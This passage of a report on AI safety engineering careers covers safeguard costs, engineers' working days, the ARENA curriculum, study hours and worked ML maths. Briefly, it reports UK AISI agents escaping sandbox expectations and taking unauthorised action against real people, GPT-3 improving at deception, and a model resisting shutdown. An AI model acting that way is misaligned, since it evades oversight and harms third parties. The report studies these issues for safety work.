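| Two classifiers, the cheaper one first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost figures compare safeguards with one another, not with the model they protect. If the older design cost about as much as the 2025 version, the newest design adds a little under 1% to the cost of running the model. This large saving is the paper's most convincing result.

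The evidence that the newest design is the safest is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. They would have expected 1.7 at the rate found for the two-classifier design. If the attempts were independent, testers would find one or none about half the time even if the new design were no better. The paper also emphasises that refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but two of the designs in its comparison refused fewer requests.

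In an earlier experiment on combining classifiers, the researchers chose the weights that performed best on the test data, then reported results on the same data. This is a mild form of the leak that Baines and colleagues worked to avoid. It probably made little difference, because equal weights did nearly as well.

Delay needs separate attention because an average can hide it. Anthropic ran the newest design on a month of real traffic, and the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage. If the second stage adds 0.3 seconds, the average delay is only 0.017 seconds, which seems too short to notice, but about one request in 18 is delayed by the full 0.3 seconds.

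In an interview with the AI engineering podcast Latent Space, Goodfire staff give similar reasons for using probes. Probes are quick and don't require running a second large model. Goodfire built some for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, to find personal data before it reached outside providers. The engineers could not train on real customers' personal data, so they had to use artificial examples and make sure the probes still worked on real text in English and Japanese.

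### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that a service handles ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It then raises 95 true alerts and 0.001 × 9,999,900, or about 10,000, false ones. The chance that any given alert is real is

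95 / (95 + 10,000) = 0.94%

so more than 99 in 100 alerts concern harmless conversations. If people reviewed them all at two minutes each, it would take about 336 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts.

Reducing false alerts would help the reviewers much more than improving detection, since catching every harmful conversation would add only five true alerts. If a second classifier dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the true ones, about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain, few enough for three or four people to review while checking each other's work. However, the system would then miss ten harmful conversations a day instead of five.

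This works only if the second classifier makes different mistakes from the first. If both flag the same harmless chemistry homework, the second removes very few false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than scores from two separate classifiers, which helps explain why the combination worked so well.

Reviewers also need logs that show why the system blocked an answer. These should include the conversation, both scores, and the versions of the model and classifiers that produced them. Because the conversations are private, engineers must control who can read them and for how long. Much of this is web and database work that needs only a user's knowledge of models.

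The system also has to work around the clock. With ten million conversations a day, the probe would send about 550,000 to the second classifier. If that classifier fails, the service can either refuse all of them, which would turn away about 23,000 conversations an hour instead of the usual 200 or so, or let them through and rely on the probe alone. The team has to choose between these options before a failure, and an on-call engineer has to notice the failure and fix it.

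Much of the work behind *Constitutional Classifiers++* was engineering. Its contribution list credits 14 of the 29 authors with infrastructure for the probes and classifiers, and two of those also helped develop the probes. Another author monitored the classifiers on real traffic. A smaller group designed and trained the classifiers, which required working ML knowledge. The infrastructure work mainly requires experience with large serving systems, which many engineers have from other industries, but managers say labs fill most of these production jobs internally.

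## Engineers' own accounts of their work

Contribution lists show who worked on which part of a project, but not how they spent their days or how much of their knowledge they used. Engineers have described both in forum replies, essays and interviews. The most detailed accounts date from 2021 to 2023, before coding agents, and later statements from some of the same employers show how the work has changed since.

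### A DeepMind engineer's answer to the forum post

A research engineer who had recently joined DeepMind's alignment team gave the most direct answer to the January 2023 forum post, describing three overlapping kinds of work. Frontend engineers mostly build chat interfaces and pages where people rate a model's answers. Some research engineers do low-level ML engineering, which means making it possible to train, query and serve large models, speeding up the code, or making a difficult analysis feasible. Others work closer to research and analyse existing models or fine-tune them to test a hypothesis about safety. The engineer thought low-level ML engineering was in especially high demand.

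The engineer regularly used "quite a bit" of knowledge of ML and deep learning, the branch of ML that uses neural networks with many layers. DeepMind expected this knowledge and tested it during the application process, though the engineer doubted that frontend applicants would face the same test. However, the engineer said that "ML theory is basically never used in my work", and guessed that this was also true at other organisations that work directly with deep learning models, though there might be exceptions.

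The forum post also asked why so many organisations with similar aims exist. The engineer replied that they have different beliefs about how dangerous AI might arise and how to prevent it and, more practically, that each team can grow only slowly. If 100 qualified people want to join a team, it can probably absorb only a handful a year, so the rest have to start an organisation, work independently or find another team. At DeepMind, engineers could spend all their time on safety, although most of the company's staff did not work on it.

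This is one person's view after a short time in the job, but it is good evidence about the entry test, which the engineer had just passed. It also agrees with the job advertisements, none of which ask for ML theory.

In December 2025 Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that over the previous year or two the team had come to need more software engineering relative to ML research. It had plenty of ideas, he said, and the hard part was implementing them. The team needed more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it", meaning get it into the product.

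Shah explains that Google has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini, its main model, that meets perhaps a hundred requirements at once. The model has to follow instructions, run fast, handle many languages and be safe. A change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at meeting any of the other requirements, so the engineer has to check them all. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't solve every problem.

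ML skills still matter on Shah's team because somebody has to build good tests of each safety measure and avoid tuning the measure so closely to the tests that it fails elsewhere. Shah is a manager describing the people he needs, so his account doesn't show how his engineers spend their time.

### What research days consist of

Around 2022, ten AI safety researchers described their daily work to interviewers. Some wrote little code. John Wentworth spent days at a whiteboard working on theory, and Dan Hendrycks, then a PhD student, mostly managed other people. None of the ten worked mainly on infrastructure, but several described days much like a research engineer's.

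At OpenAI, William Saunders had meetings three days a week, usually one or two a day, and the company tried to keep the other two days free. Some of his experiments needed data from paid contractors. He decided how to collect it, built the frontend and backend of the page they used, and monitored their answers in case they had misunderstood the task. For other experiments, the data already existed, and he changed the algorithms and hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each training step). The frontend work and data cleaning that the forum post had asked about separately were both part of running his experiments.

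On a day of experiments, Alex Turner spent about six hours coding, one hour reading and one or two talking with people. Ramana Kumar, at DeepMind, worked from ten to six. He spent about half his time reading, coding, debugging and writing, either alone or with one close collaborator, and the other half in larger groups.

Ethan Perez said he took about a month to choose an idea, one to six months to implement it and run experiments, and another month to finish the experiments and write the paper, so a successful project lasted three to eight months. He liked to write code during the day, run it overnight and look at the results in the morning. He also preferred to modify existing code, because when code written from scratch fails, it is hard to tell which part is wrong.

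Many of those coding hours go to what Leo Gao, an ML researcher, calls "stupid problems". He used to assume that researchers eventually learn to fix them all and can then spend their time on real research, but he found that the problems get harder as researchers gain experience. A beginner struggles to install CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's GPUs. An experienced researcher looks for a deadlock, in which parts of a distributed training job wait for each other forever, or for the calculation that produced an invalid number halfway through training.

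Gao advises people to treat understanding and debugging code as most of the job. When he still saw bugs as interruptions, he would search for the error message and run whatever command came up. This is often a good first step, but people can keep doing it long after they should have started reading the code. One reader with decades of experience in science and engineering agreed, while another said that mathematics research is nothing like this.

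One reader hoped researchers could hand their bugs to a Python specialist. The reply was that explaining enough of the context is hard, and that anybody who needs little explanation is probably good enough to choose their own projects. Researchers with a new idea also have trouble recruiting engineers before they have results, and they can't get results without engineering. These difficulties help explain why employers want research engineers who can do both the research and the engineering.

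Gao described AI taking over the search-and-try routine as a future development, but coding agents can now do much of it. *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a guide by an engineer in Christchurch, New Zealand, mentions that people now write code with language models all the time. The guide still calls linear algebra essential and recommends PyTorch, Inspect, and the standard tools for tracking code changes and running containers. Engineers presumably now spend less time finding a command that makes an error disappear and more time checking that the agent's fix hasn't changed the experiment.

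### A research engineer's week, reconstructed

No engineer has published a full diary of a week in 2026, but the available accounts can be combined into a plausible week for someone who evaluates models. According to METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff Evaluation Execution*, staff currently connect new models to METR's agent software, run them on tasks and check the results carefully. They also design graphs and write up conclusions for regulators, social media and system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. The head of a research team at UK AISI says its members record their predictions before an experiment and ask others to look for flaws in the results.

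| Day | Work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Two meetings about which experiments to run; an hour of reading; writing down predictions | Saunders for the meetings, Turner for the reading, the UK AISI team head for the predictions |
| Tuesday | Six hours connecting a new model to the agent software, with help from a coding agent; starting a run in the evening | METR for the task, Turner for the hours, Perez for the overnight run, the Christchurch engineer for AI-written code |
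| Wednesday | Finding out why the run failed; one meeting; restarting the run | Gao for the debugging, Saunders for the meeting |
| Thursday | Checking the results, changing one thing and running the test again | METR for the checks, Perez for the repeated runs |
| Friday | A project discussion with a larger group; making graphs and drafting conclusions | Kumar for the discussion, METR for the graphs and drafts |

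The order of the days is invented, but the meetings and coding hours come from the older accounts. The coding hours are the least reliable part, because a coding agent may now write in minutes what took Turner an afternoon. The week would also look different on other teams, even for someone with the same job title.

### Why Anthropic wanted engineers more than researchers

In *AI safety needs great engineers* (2021), Andy Jones argued that the field needed engineers because its work was changing. People in AI safety could once only predict what might go wrong with powerful AI. After OpenAI released GPT-3, a surprisingly capable language model, in 2020, they could run experiments on a real system. These experiments needed custom software running to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage projects of that size. Anthropic wanted more researchers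 too, he wrote, but a shortage of engineers was limiting its safety work. Several other organisations had told him the same.

In a later comment, Jones said that candidates mostly lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems, "not particularly ML". Numerical systems are programs that do large amounts of arithmetic quickly and accurately.

Jones thought many engineers avoided engineering jobs because they imagined researchers writing interesting prototypes and leaving the engineers to clean them up. At Anthropic the prototypes needed serious engineering, so the two jobs overlapped. Some of the "most pure" engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, which show how a model improves during training. One of the purest researchers spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different computers use to call each other. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers.

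Jones was recruiting for his employer, and he made his argument when far fewer people were trying to enter the field. Four years later, Shah also described implementation as the bottleneck. Jones needed engineers to make experiments possible, whereas Shah needs them to get known safety measures into a product without breaking it. An engineer who has spent years releasing changes to a large product has useful experience for Shah's problem, even if they have never worked on numerical systems.

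### An infrastructure engineer at Anthropic

Jones wrote that the new hire who had most excited his colleagues was an engineer who built academic clusters as a hobby. The description fits Nova DasSarma, who was Anthropic's lead systems architect by March 2022. That month, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Nova DasSarma information security and AI systems*, she said that many ML experiments are simple in concept but take "pretty ridiculous engineering efforts" to run, and that much of her job was to make those efforts possible.

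Her biggest concern was deciding how large a computer each kind of experiment needed. The decision involved very large sums of money, and different parts of the hardware or software began to fail at different sizes. She also looked for whatever left expensive chips idle. A GPU can't start a calculation until its data arrives, and it may have to stop if it can't send its results, so the network, memory and software all have to keep up.

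Sharing GPUs also makes a big difference. If ten researchers each have their own GPU and, as in one of DasSarma's examples, use it 20% of the time, eight of the ten GPUs are idle on average. A researcher who wants to try eight settings, each taking six hours, needs 48 hours on one GPU but six hours on eight. The advantage shrinks before a conference deadline, when everybody wants the GPUs at once.

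DasSarma was also responsible for security. A model's weights might take up only a few gigabytes but cost millions of dollars to produce, so they are an attractive target for thieves. She recommended limiting who can access them and raising an alarm at suspicious access, such as a login from Nebraska when all the staff are in San Francisco. She also worried that a widely used test environment ran model-written code without properly isolating it.

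Outside Anthropic, DasSarma had co-founded Hofvarpnir Studios, a nonprofit that was building a cluster for academic safety researchers. She helped the researchers package their programs into containers and wrote software to send each job to a suitable machine. This was difficult because the machines had different graphics cards, memory and storage, while Anthropic's were all alike. The team also had to take the faceplate off one machine to fit it into a rack that was a centimetre narrower than advertised.

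When Wiblin asked how ideas about the future of AI should affect security priorities, DasSarma answered but said the subject was somewhat beyond her expertise. She had studied information systems and worked as a system administrator and data engineer. She had also trained models that alerted human moderators to heated online conversations, and she thought a colleague at Anthropic valued her experience running ML in a live service. Her account supports the claim that infrastructure engineers can contribute without ML theory, but she already had some experience with ML.

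By 2026 engineers also had to protect their systems from the models they were testing. In April UK AISI reported that its staff had put an open-source agent in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite their precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. By the end of September the institute had disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. On 1 October it described the changes it had recently made to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained.

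### An infrastructure engineer's week, reconstructed

Most of the week described here comes from DasSarma's interview. A job advertisement (METR, 2026) is the source for one current task, running the cloud services for Inspect and for METR's own evaluation platform, Hawk.

| Day | Work | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Estimating how many GPUs the next experiments need and what they will cost | DasSarma |
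| Tuesday | Updating the cloud services that run evaluations and checking that nothing else has broken | METR for the services, DasSarma for the trouble with updates |
| Wednesday | Packaging a researcher's program in a container; finding out why jobs are waiting while GPUs are idle | DasSarma |
| Thursday | Checking who can reach the model weights; looking for information that an agent could find in its sandbox | DasSarma for the weights, UK AISI for the sandbox |
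| Friday | Fixing a hardware fault; finding spare GPUs for a researcher with a conference deadline | DasSarma |

DasSarma doesn't say how many hours she spent on each task, so giving every task a similar amount of time is a guess. An engineer who rents all the computers from a cloud company may never work on a server rack, and a fault in a running service could easily take several of these days. The week contains no ML theory and little ML of any kind, though the engineer can't make a good estimate on Monday without understanding how training uses GPUs.

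### Product engineers

Ought, the nonprofit behind the AI research assistant Elicit, argued in *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) that safety researchers need people who can build real systems and find out whether the researchers' ideas work outside the laboratory. One project was a tool that displays each step of a model's reasoning. Ought considered this safety work because people can more easily trust an AI system if they can follow how it reaches a decision. The backend work required no ML experience, though good computer science fundamentals would help. The frontend work involved designing a way to show a huge, irregular diagram so that users could see its overall shape and still read the details.

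Ought also wanted an infrastructure engineer to build a layer between its own code and the many models it used. The layer would switch to another model when one failed, send some traffic to a second model for comparison, and save questions and answers as training data for future models. Ought considered this safety work because the saved examples could train a new model to replace a long and expensive chain of reasoning steps. Training models this way is part of one proposal for building AI more safely. Ought admitted that its staff had to balance useful features against research, and that too many crowd-pleasing features would slow the research.

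In 2023 the DeepMind engineer had mostly associated frontend work with ratings and chat. By 2026 Apollo Research also wanted a full-stack engineer for Watcher, the monitor it sells, along with a product security engineer and a "forward deployed" engineer, a role that usually involves working directly with customers to fit a product into their systems. Ought and Apollo were recruiting, so their descriptions are probably more favourable than an employee's private account would be.

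### What people dislike

Many of the complaints are about not knowing what to do next. Saunders enjoyed coding tasks with a clear result but disliked choosing between several ways of collecting the same data. He also became anxious when a project got stuck and might lead nowhere. Kumar sometimes drifted between options because none of them seemed right.

Newcomers can be asked to withhold results before their planned projects begin. Jay Bailey, in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* (2024), recalls joining a research programme where the projects weren't ready. While they waited, he and another participant tested whether GPT-3 became better at deception when it reasoned step by step. It did, and they wrote up the result within a day or two. Their supervisor asked them not to publish it in case it helped people make AI more capable. Bailey disagreed about the danger, and a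 year later Apollo Research demonstrated an improved version at an international summit.

Work also goes to waste for technical reasons. Ought tried to make its assistant summarise several papers in one or two sentences, but its best model made up facts and credited findings to the wrong papers, so the staff had to find another method. They also knew that better models would make some of their workarounds obsolete. In an earlier job at a US biotechnology centre, DasSarma spent several months on an operating system upgrade that broke user lookup, and she left without solving the problem. She advises anyone interested in infrastructure to have a high tolerance for frustration.

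Even successful projects end with tedious work. Scott Emmons, one of the ten researchers, disliked adjusting the font sizes in his figures and checking that all his experiments used consistent settings.

The only deadlines mentioned in these complaints are for conferences. Deadlines before a model release are probably worse, since Shah says Google DeepMind tests for present-day harms before every launch and won't release a model if the results are bad enough. An engineer whose test breaks in the week before a launch could delay it, but none of these accounts describes such a week.

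Some research engineers have also complained about their status. In an older online discussion, Beth Barnes, who now runs METR, said she knew research engineers at DeepMind who had found it hard to lead projects because of their job title. Shah asked her for details. Replying to others, he said he could name two research engineers in safety who were leading projects at the time, and that research scientists led more often because they had more experience. His team has since moved towards treating everybody as technical staff, which may have reduced the problem.

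Engineers considering a government job may worry about bureaucracy. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Geoffrey Irving says that friction at UK AISI has in many ways decreased as the institute has produced results. He also calls the job his favourite to date. He was about to leave, so he had less reason than most to flatter his employer, but he was staying on as an adviser and encouraging people to apply. As chief scientist, he dealt with different problems from an engineer's, and by the end about 80% of his advisory work was on broad questions across the institute's research teams.

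### Who is missing from these accounts

Nearly all these people got into the field, and many were recruiting when they described it. The interviewers who spoke to the ten researchers warned readers about this. People who failed the interviews, or left after a few months, would probably describe the work as less enjoyable and the field as much harder to enter.

The bias probably matters less for the question of how much ML theory engineers need. Someone who enjoys the job has no obvious reason to hide that it involves proving theorems, and Wentworth and Turner both talked happily about doing mathematics. However, experienced engineers may underestimate how much working ML knowledge they use, because they learned it so long ago that it feels like common sense.

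*My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* is a rare account by someone who aimed for a research engineer job at an AI lab and didn't get one that year. The writer had a grant and completed an ML safety bootcamp, but afterwards had no stable income and was unsure whether the work was a good fit. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the writer emigrated that summer while trying to learn the new field. The writer's biggest drawback was not being able to read English quickly enough to keep up with the research.

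## What courses teach and what entry tests examine

Course syllabuses list the machine learning that experienced engineers may forget they know. One of the most relevant is from ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a London bootcamp that prepares people for technical AI safety work. It lasts five weeks, but people who already know the basics can skip the first. It had run eight times by the summer of 2026, and its organisers scheduled the ninth round for 5 October to 6 November. They cover travel, housing and food but don't pay participants for their time, so an engineer with a job gives up about a month's pay.

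### ARENA's curriculum, chapter by chapter

The exercises in the ARENA curriculum are free online. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (Kaieda, 2026), a learning log on a Japanese company's blog, lists five chapters with 33 sets of exercises in total.

Chapter 0 covers the fundamentals in six sets. Students learn PyTorch, train networks that recognise images, and write their own version of backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how each weight affects the loss. PyTorch normally does this automatically, but writing it once makes it easier to see why a network has stopped learning.

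Chapter 1 is the largest, with twelve sets. Students build GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and then study how such models work internally. One exercise traces how GPT-2 predicts "Mary" as the next word after "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Others cover probes and sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic and Goodfire use at a much larger scale. Students don't have to do all twelve sets. *New ARENA material* announced several additions in early 2026. It recommends only the transformer-building set as preparation for all of these additions, plus an introduction to interpretability for some.

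The five sets of Chapter 2 teach reinforcement learning, first in simple games and then on language models. In one method, a network learns to estimate the value of each possible action, meaning the total reward that will follow it. After every move, the training program calculates a target for that estimate:

target = r + γ × (highest estimated value among the next actions)

Here r is the reward just received, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the best next action has an estimated value of 5, the target is 5.5. If the network had estimated 4, training pushes its estimate up. Students also implement proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much one update can change the model's behaviour, and use it to train a language model on human ratings.

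Chapter 3 covers evaluations, also in five sets. Students choose a harm to test for, use a language model to write multiple-choice questions about it, and run the test in Inspect. They then build agents and study AI control, which means preventing a model from causing harm even if it is unsafe.

ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, wrote Chapter 4, on alignment science. Its five sets are mostly guided reproductions of recent safety experiments. In one, students investigate whether a model that resisted being switched off was pursuing an aim of its own or had misunderstood the task. In another, they explain why an experiment failed. In the last set they build a small version of Petri, a tool in which one model holds long conversations with another to draw out bad behaviour.

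The bootcamp ends with a week-long project, usually the reproduction of a paper. Each of the sets added in 2026 takes one or two days. If the older ones are about as long, all 33 would take 33 to 66 days, but the bootcamp has only 20 days of teaching, so participants can't finish everything. Several in the eighth round said they got through only about half of the interpretability material. The curriculum is better read as a range of topics to choose from than as a list of what every research engineer knows.

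None of the chapters is about ML theory in the strict sense. Students turn many equations into code, but they don't prove anything about how a model will perform on unseen data.

ARENA's stated entry requirements are modest. It wants applicants who code well in Python and have "some knowledge" of linear algebra, calculus and probability. It then sends them about eight hours of preparatory work on PyTorch, linear algebra and einops, a tool for rearranging arrays of numbers. Earlier, for its fifth round, ARENA asked for relatively strong maths, such as a year of applied maths at university. The newer requirements sound easier, but competition for places has increased since then.

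Kaieda found the maths readable and mostly got stuck on the shapes of arrays. For example, eight documents of 100 tokens each, with 768 activations per token, make an array of shape 8 × 100 × 768, and the student has to keep track of what each dimension means while the code rearranges them. Kaieda thinks students need enough linear algebra to explain in words what multiplying two matrices does, but don't need to follow proofs.

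### Who gets into ARENA, and what happens afterwards

ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth round, in May and June 2026, and chose participants through a coding test and an interview. Its report lists 30 offers in one place and 35 people selected in another, so it accepted 5% or 6% of applicants. The participants were unusually able before the course began, so their later achievements may not be due to the course alone.

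The 26 people who finished the course rated their own skills out of ten before and after it. The average rating rose from 4.3 to 7.0 for PyTorch, from 6.6 to 9.2 for building a simple transformer, and from 2.9 to 7.6 for building an agent with PPO. These ratings measure confidence, and nobody checked them with an exam.

Participants also estimated how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone:

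| Part of the course | Time in the bootcamp | Estimated time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 1 week | 2.6 weeks |
| Transformers and interpretability | 1 week | 2.4 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 week | 3.3 weeks |
| Evaluations | 1 week | 1.3 weeks |

The total is 9.6 weeks, or about 380 hours at 40 hours a week. Evaluations take up only about 50 of those hours, so somebody who wants to build evaluation tools may need far less preparation than somebody who wants to train models, though the estimate assumes they have already done the earlier weeks. Participants also wanted more teaching on what makes an evaluation good, including baselines and statistical significance, which are easy to get wrong even when the code works.

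Only one of the 26 was a software engineer when the course began, and only four had more than a year of professional software experience. In the previous round, seven of the 29 participants were software engineers. For that round, ARENA reports a similar total of 9.4 weeks, but only 1.6 weeks for the fundamentals. Perhaps engineers learn the basics faster, but that group also rated its knowledge of neural networks higher at the start.

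ARENA's job results don't show whether the course gets people hired. Six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before the course. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants were at the venue, where several AI safety organisations have offices. Eight were applying, five planned to apply, and one was moving into a related field. After the sixth round, ARENA reported that four participants had offers, some of them to continue work they were already doing. These surveys happen at the end of the course, too early to find out who gets a job later. Some former participants work at Apollo Research, METR and UK AISI, but ARENA doesn't report what share of its graduates do.

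One participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to study at all, more than the speed of learning. An engineer who can study steadily alone may therefore lose less by staying at home, though they would still miss out on the contacts.

### Why study guides disagree about the hours

Advice on how long engineers should study before applying ranges from no time to 1,400 hours. Their starting point and the job they want explain most of the difference.

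In 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Google Brain, described two kinds of engineering job on safety teams. Some required no ML, and anybody good enough to pass a Google software engineering interview could apply for them straight away. Others involved implementing and debugging ML algorithms, and for those an engineer who knew the basics needed at least 200 more hours of focused practice.

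Olsson wanted that practice to be narrow. She suggested picking one area of ML that a particular employer worked on, reading a few dozen of its main papers and reimplementing a few basic algorithms. Engineers didn't need to know the latest papers, invent anything or work on safety yet. She also advised them to tell the team what they planned to study, because its manager could warn them off skills the job didn't require.

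In January 2018, Daniel Ziegler was a strong software engineer who knew only basic machine learning. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, what to learn, and spent about six full-time weeks studying reinforcement learning with a housemate. They got through 20 to 30 papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it. That comes to 40 to 60 hours, at most a quarter of the time. They spent much of the rest implementing algorithms.

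They spent between two and ten days on each algorithm, starting with very easy games and moving on to harder ones. When an algorithm only partly worked, they looked for bugs before adjusting its settings. They reread the code and tracked measurements such as entropy, which shows how varied the program's choices are. If entropy collapses early, the program has probably stopped trying new actions. To match OpenAI's version of PPO, they had to copy small details, such as how it prepared the game's images. Ziegler then interviewed at OpenAI and joined its safety team as an ML engineer. He later wished he had spent a little more time on the underlying concepts and mathematics.

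*Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (2022) gives a much larger figure, 700 to 1,400 hours, because it takes people from being unable to program to designing original experiments. It has seven levels of 100 to 200 hours each: AI safety, programming, ML, deep learning, transformers, reimplementing at least five papers, and original research. An engineer who can already program, knows something about AI safety and doesn't want to lead research has four levels left, or 400 to 800 hours.

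That is still well above Ziegler's figure of about 240 hours. He studied one area for one team, while the 2022 guide covers ML more broadly so that readers don't specialise too early. The guide's hours are also guesses by someone who was not yet a research engineer and had not done everything on the list. One reader objected to an even tougher suggestion, that a good candidate should be able to reproduce a paper in 10 to 20 hours, because DeepMind had said it would interview people who could do so in a few hundred.

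BlueDot Impact tells experienced engineers that they don't have to spend hundreds of hours on ML, but it is referring to other work, such as building tools for researchers or getting more use out of expensive GPUs. It thinks a basic understanding of AI systems is also enough for some research, such as checking whether a safety technique that works on one model also works on another, or reproducing a paper with a single change. For engineers who want to learn more ML, it recommends studying ARENA's material independently.

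| Source | Starting point | Goal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2018 | Strong software engineer | Software job on a safety team | None |
| 80,000 Hours, 2018 | Strong software engineer with basic ML | Implementing and debugging ML algorithms | At least 200 hours |
| Ziegler's own study, 2018 | Strong software engineer with basic ML | One ML job at OpenAI | About 240 hours |
| ARENA, studied alone | Good Python programmer with some maths | The material taught in the bootcamp | About 380 hours |
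| *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* | Complete beginner | Original experiments | 700–1,400 hours |
| BlueDot Impact | Experienced software engineer | Tools, scaling and simple experiments | Enough for the task |

Ziegler's example suggests that choosing a job before studying saves more time than studying faster. In its newer guide, 80,000 Hours also advises choosing a job first, because the knowledge required varies hugely between jobs and people learn a great deal at work.

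Some of these figures may now be too high because coding agents can speed up the work. ARENA used to recommend doing the exercises without AI assistance. *New ARENA material* now leans towards using a language model to speed up most of the work and completing by hand only the exercises that seem worth it. Kaieda used a coding agent to answer questions and set up extra experiments while going through the material. Neither source reports how many hours this saves.

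### The mathematics in working ML knowledge

Much of the mathematics in a transformer is in attention, the operation through which the model uses earlier tokens to interpret the current one:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these lists, one row per token, and d is the length of each query and key. The model compares the current token's query with the key of every token it is allowed to see, and a close match gives a high score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses these weights to average the values.

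Suppose the current query is (1, 1, 0, 0) and there are two tokens to compare it with, whose keys are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives scores of 2 and 0. As d is 4, the model divides both by √4 = 2, which leaves 1 and 0. Softmax then gives

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.73

for the first token and 0.27 for the second. If their values are (4, 0) and (0, 2), the result is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54), so most of the information comes from the first token.

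An engineer who understands this can find bugs that produce no error message. With 100 tokens, the scores form a table of 100 rows and 100 columns. The weights in each row should add up to 1, but code that makes each column add up to 1 instead will still run, because the table is square. Another common mistake is to let the model see later tokens during training. The loss then falls sharply because the model can copy the answer, but the text it generates afterwards is nonsense.

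The loss for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and if p is 0.9, it is 0.11. Engineers can also use this formula as a quick check on new code. An untrained model that can choose among 50,000 tokens should give each a probability of about 1/50,000, so its loss should start near ln 50,000 = 10.8. If it starts at 30, something is wrong, and the engineer can stop the run before it wastes money.

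Training lowers the loss by changing each weight, w, a little:

new w = old w − η × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has only four possible tokens, all with a score of 0, so each has a probability of 0.25. The right token's score is w × 2, where 2 is an activation and w is currently 0. The slope of the loss with respect to that score is p − 1 = −0.75. The chain rule from calculus multiplies this by the activation, so the slope with respect to w is −1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 0.15 and the score rises to 0.3. This raises the right token's probability to e^0.3 / (e^0.3 + 3) = 0.31 and lowers the loss from 1.39 to 1.17.

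PyTorch calculates gradients, so engineers rarely work them out by hand. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* notes that people can now train networks without knowing much of this maths, and 80,000 Hours considers maths much less important than programming and practical ML. The maths, all of it first-year university material, is most useful when training goes wrong and someone has to work out which number is suspicious.

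### What a piece of ML theory looks like

ML theory uses mathematics for a different purpose. A basic theorem limits how far a model's error rate on new data can differ from its error rate on the examples used to choose it. Let H be a finite set of possible models, fixed in advance, and let |H| be the number of models in it. Someone tests them on n independent examples from the same source as the new data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every model in H is at most

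√((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

The proof is short. For a single model, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of a gap larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of |H| models has such a gap is at most |H| times as large, or 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

The theorem can be useful when there are few models to choose from. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 versions of a safety classifier on 10,000 labelled conversations and picks the best. With δ = 0.05, the gap is at most √((6.91 + 3.69) / 20,000) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. The limit for a single version chosen in advance would be 1.4 points, so testing 1,000 versions raises it by only 0.9 points.

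The same formula is useless for a large neural network. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln|H| is about 11.1 billion. With a billion training examples, the limit is √(11.1 / 2) = 2.35. The gap can't exceed 1 because error rates can't, so a limit of 2.35 rules nothing out. Lowering the limit to 0.05 would take about 2.2 trillion independent examples.

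Theorists have developed sharper methods that don't treat every setting of the weights as equally likely, and explaining why huge networks work so well on new data is a serious research problem. But a research engineer who wants to know whether a fine-tuned model works on new data will test it on examples outside the training set, because this is quicker and gives a useful estimate.

### Where theory is needed

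Theoretical alignment research is the clearest exception. 80,000 Hours describes it as looking for properties a safe learning algorithm should have, then developing algorithms with those properties or ways to check whether a system has them. One well-known problem is how to get an AI system to report truthfully what it knows. Experiments can show that a method works on current models, but researchers who want assurance about much more capable systems may need a proof, or at least a precise definition of what the method should achieve.

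80,000 Hours suggests that anyone who could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in maths or theoretical computer science is probably suited to theoretical AI safety research, though the Alignment Research Center was open to people with no research background. As a trial, 80,000 Hours proposes spending 10 to 100 hours reading about one problem and another 10 to 100 trying to come up with new ideas about it. Theoretical research takes less engineering than experimental work and more knowledge of AI safety. Most openings for people who don't lead research are probably in universities.

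People who design new learning algorithms may also need theory, for example to prove that a method converges or that its errors stay within a limit. But many successful algorithms came from experiments, and an engineer can implement PPO correctly without being able to prove anything about it.

### Coding tests, interviews and work trials

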